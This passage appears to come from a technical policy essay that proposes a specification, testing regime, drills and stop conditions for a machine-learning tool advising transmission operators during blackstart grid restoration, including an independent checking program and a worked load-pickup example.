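Having an operator check a tool's advice also leaves substantial risk. Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 2 percent of steps, independently, over a restoration of 50 steps. Without a check, the chance of at least one bad step is 64 percent. If the operator catches half the errors, the chance that at least one gets through is still 39 percent. The operator may catch fewer as the tool becomes more reliable, because people stop looking closely at advice that is nearly always right.

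There is little direct evidence about how grid operators would respond to algorithmic recommendations. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure operators' trust, workload and performance when a neural network suggests how to prevent overloads. The method is useful, but the researchers tried it on only one participant, too few to show whether operators in general would trust such a tool too much or too little. Reliance can also grow over the years. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a report on a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

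### A proposed specification for one advisory tool

The specification below is a proposal, not a NERC rule. It is for a tool that recommends the next step to a transmission operator restoring its grid from blackstart resources. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would have to study its grid to set its own.

The permitted range would be as follows:

- The tool recommends one step and two alternatives. It receives data from the control system but has no connection that could operate a breaker.
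- It uses only the blackstart resources and cranking paths in the approved plan, including listed substitutes.
- It limits each load pickup to 5 percent of the generating capacity online, counting heating load at two and a half times its normal level. It must also predict that frequency will stay above 59.75 hertz.
- It follows the plan's priorities, such as power for nuclear plants. Nobody can change their weights during a blackout.
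- It makes no recommendation about joining another company's island, because the reliability coordinator directs that.

A second, simpler program would check every recommendation against these limits. Different people should write it, so that the two programs are less likely to share a mistake. If all the listed paths fail, the tool may show an unlisted path, clearly marked as outside the plan. To use it, the operator would need agreement from the coordinator or, if the coordinator is unreachable, from a person named in the plan.

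The plan would name the exact version of the tool, and both control rooms would run that version. Different changes need different treatment:

| Change | What the company must do first |
|---|---|
| A line is out of service, or a generator's start time has changed | Enter the change and log it |
| The grid has changed permanently | Update the tool's model, repeat the tests and revise the plan where R4 requires it |
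| The company wants to retrain the model, change its weights or update its software | Repeat the tests and get the coordinator's approval |
| Someone wants to change anything except the data during a blackout | Wait until the restoration is over |

Some of the data already exists. EOP-005-3 requires blackstart owners to report known changes in a unit's capability within 24 hours, and to record how long each unit took to start in its test. The tool should use those recorded times instead of the manufacturer's figures.

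The coordinator's staff would review the limits and the test results without having to judge the machine learning model itself, much as they now review a plan without repeating the studies behind it.

Before approval, the company would run the tool through 600 simulated blackouts on a model of its whole grid. The cases would include failed starts, false breaker readings and unexpectedly high demand. If the tool breaks no limit in n randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate in cases of that kind is, with 95 percent confidence, below about

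3 / n

For 600 cases this is 0.5 percent. The figure doesn't apply to blackouts unlike those in the test, so the company would search for the worst cases as well as testing random ones. Each test would run on a copy of the complete control software with the latest updates, for as long as a real restoration might take, because Duke's rotation tool passed smaller tests and then failed in use. The company would also compare the tool with its own written plan and a conventional optimizer. If a learned model is not clearly better than the optimizer, the company should use the optimizer, which is easier to check.

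Drills would compare operators with and without the tool. One shift would use it in scenario A but not in scenario B, and another shift would do the reverse, so that neither a stronger team nor an easier scenario could account for the whole difference. Organizers would record how long it took to get power to nuclear plants, the load restored each hour and any islands that collapsed. They could also measure the operators' workload and how far equipment exceeded its limits, as in Wenskovitch and colleagues' method. They would plant three bad recommendations in each drill and count how many the operators caught. A few drills would reveal only large effects, but operators who accepted all three bad recommendations would still learn of their mistakes before a real blackout.

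Operators would stop using the tool in any of these cases:

- The checking program rejects two recommendations in a row.
- The tool takes more than two minutes to answer.
- Staff can't confirm the breaker positions on the next path.
- The operator no longer trusts it, for any reason. The operator can record the reason later.

Both control rooms would have the plan on paper, with diagrams and a table of permitted load pickups. Every 30 minutes the tool would print the live lines, the load and generation in each island, and the next three steps. If the tool failed, operators could work from the latest printout.

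Suppose an island has 300 megawatts of capacity online, so the largest permitted pickup is 15 megawatts. The tool proposes a feeder that normally carries 12 megawatts, mostly for heating, and wrongly uses that figure as the expected load. The checking program calculates 30 megawatts and rejects the feeder. The tool then proposes two feeders that normally carry 5 and 4 megawatts but could draw 12.5 and 10 when picked up. Both are within the limit, and the larger would lower the settled frequency by about 0.125 hertz. The operator knows from a phone call that a crew is still working on the larger feeder, and picks the smaller one. The log records the tool's version, its data, the rejected feeder, both alternatives and the operator's reason. An investigator could later see that the tool had underestimated the heating load and had no information about the crew.
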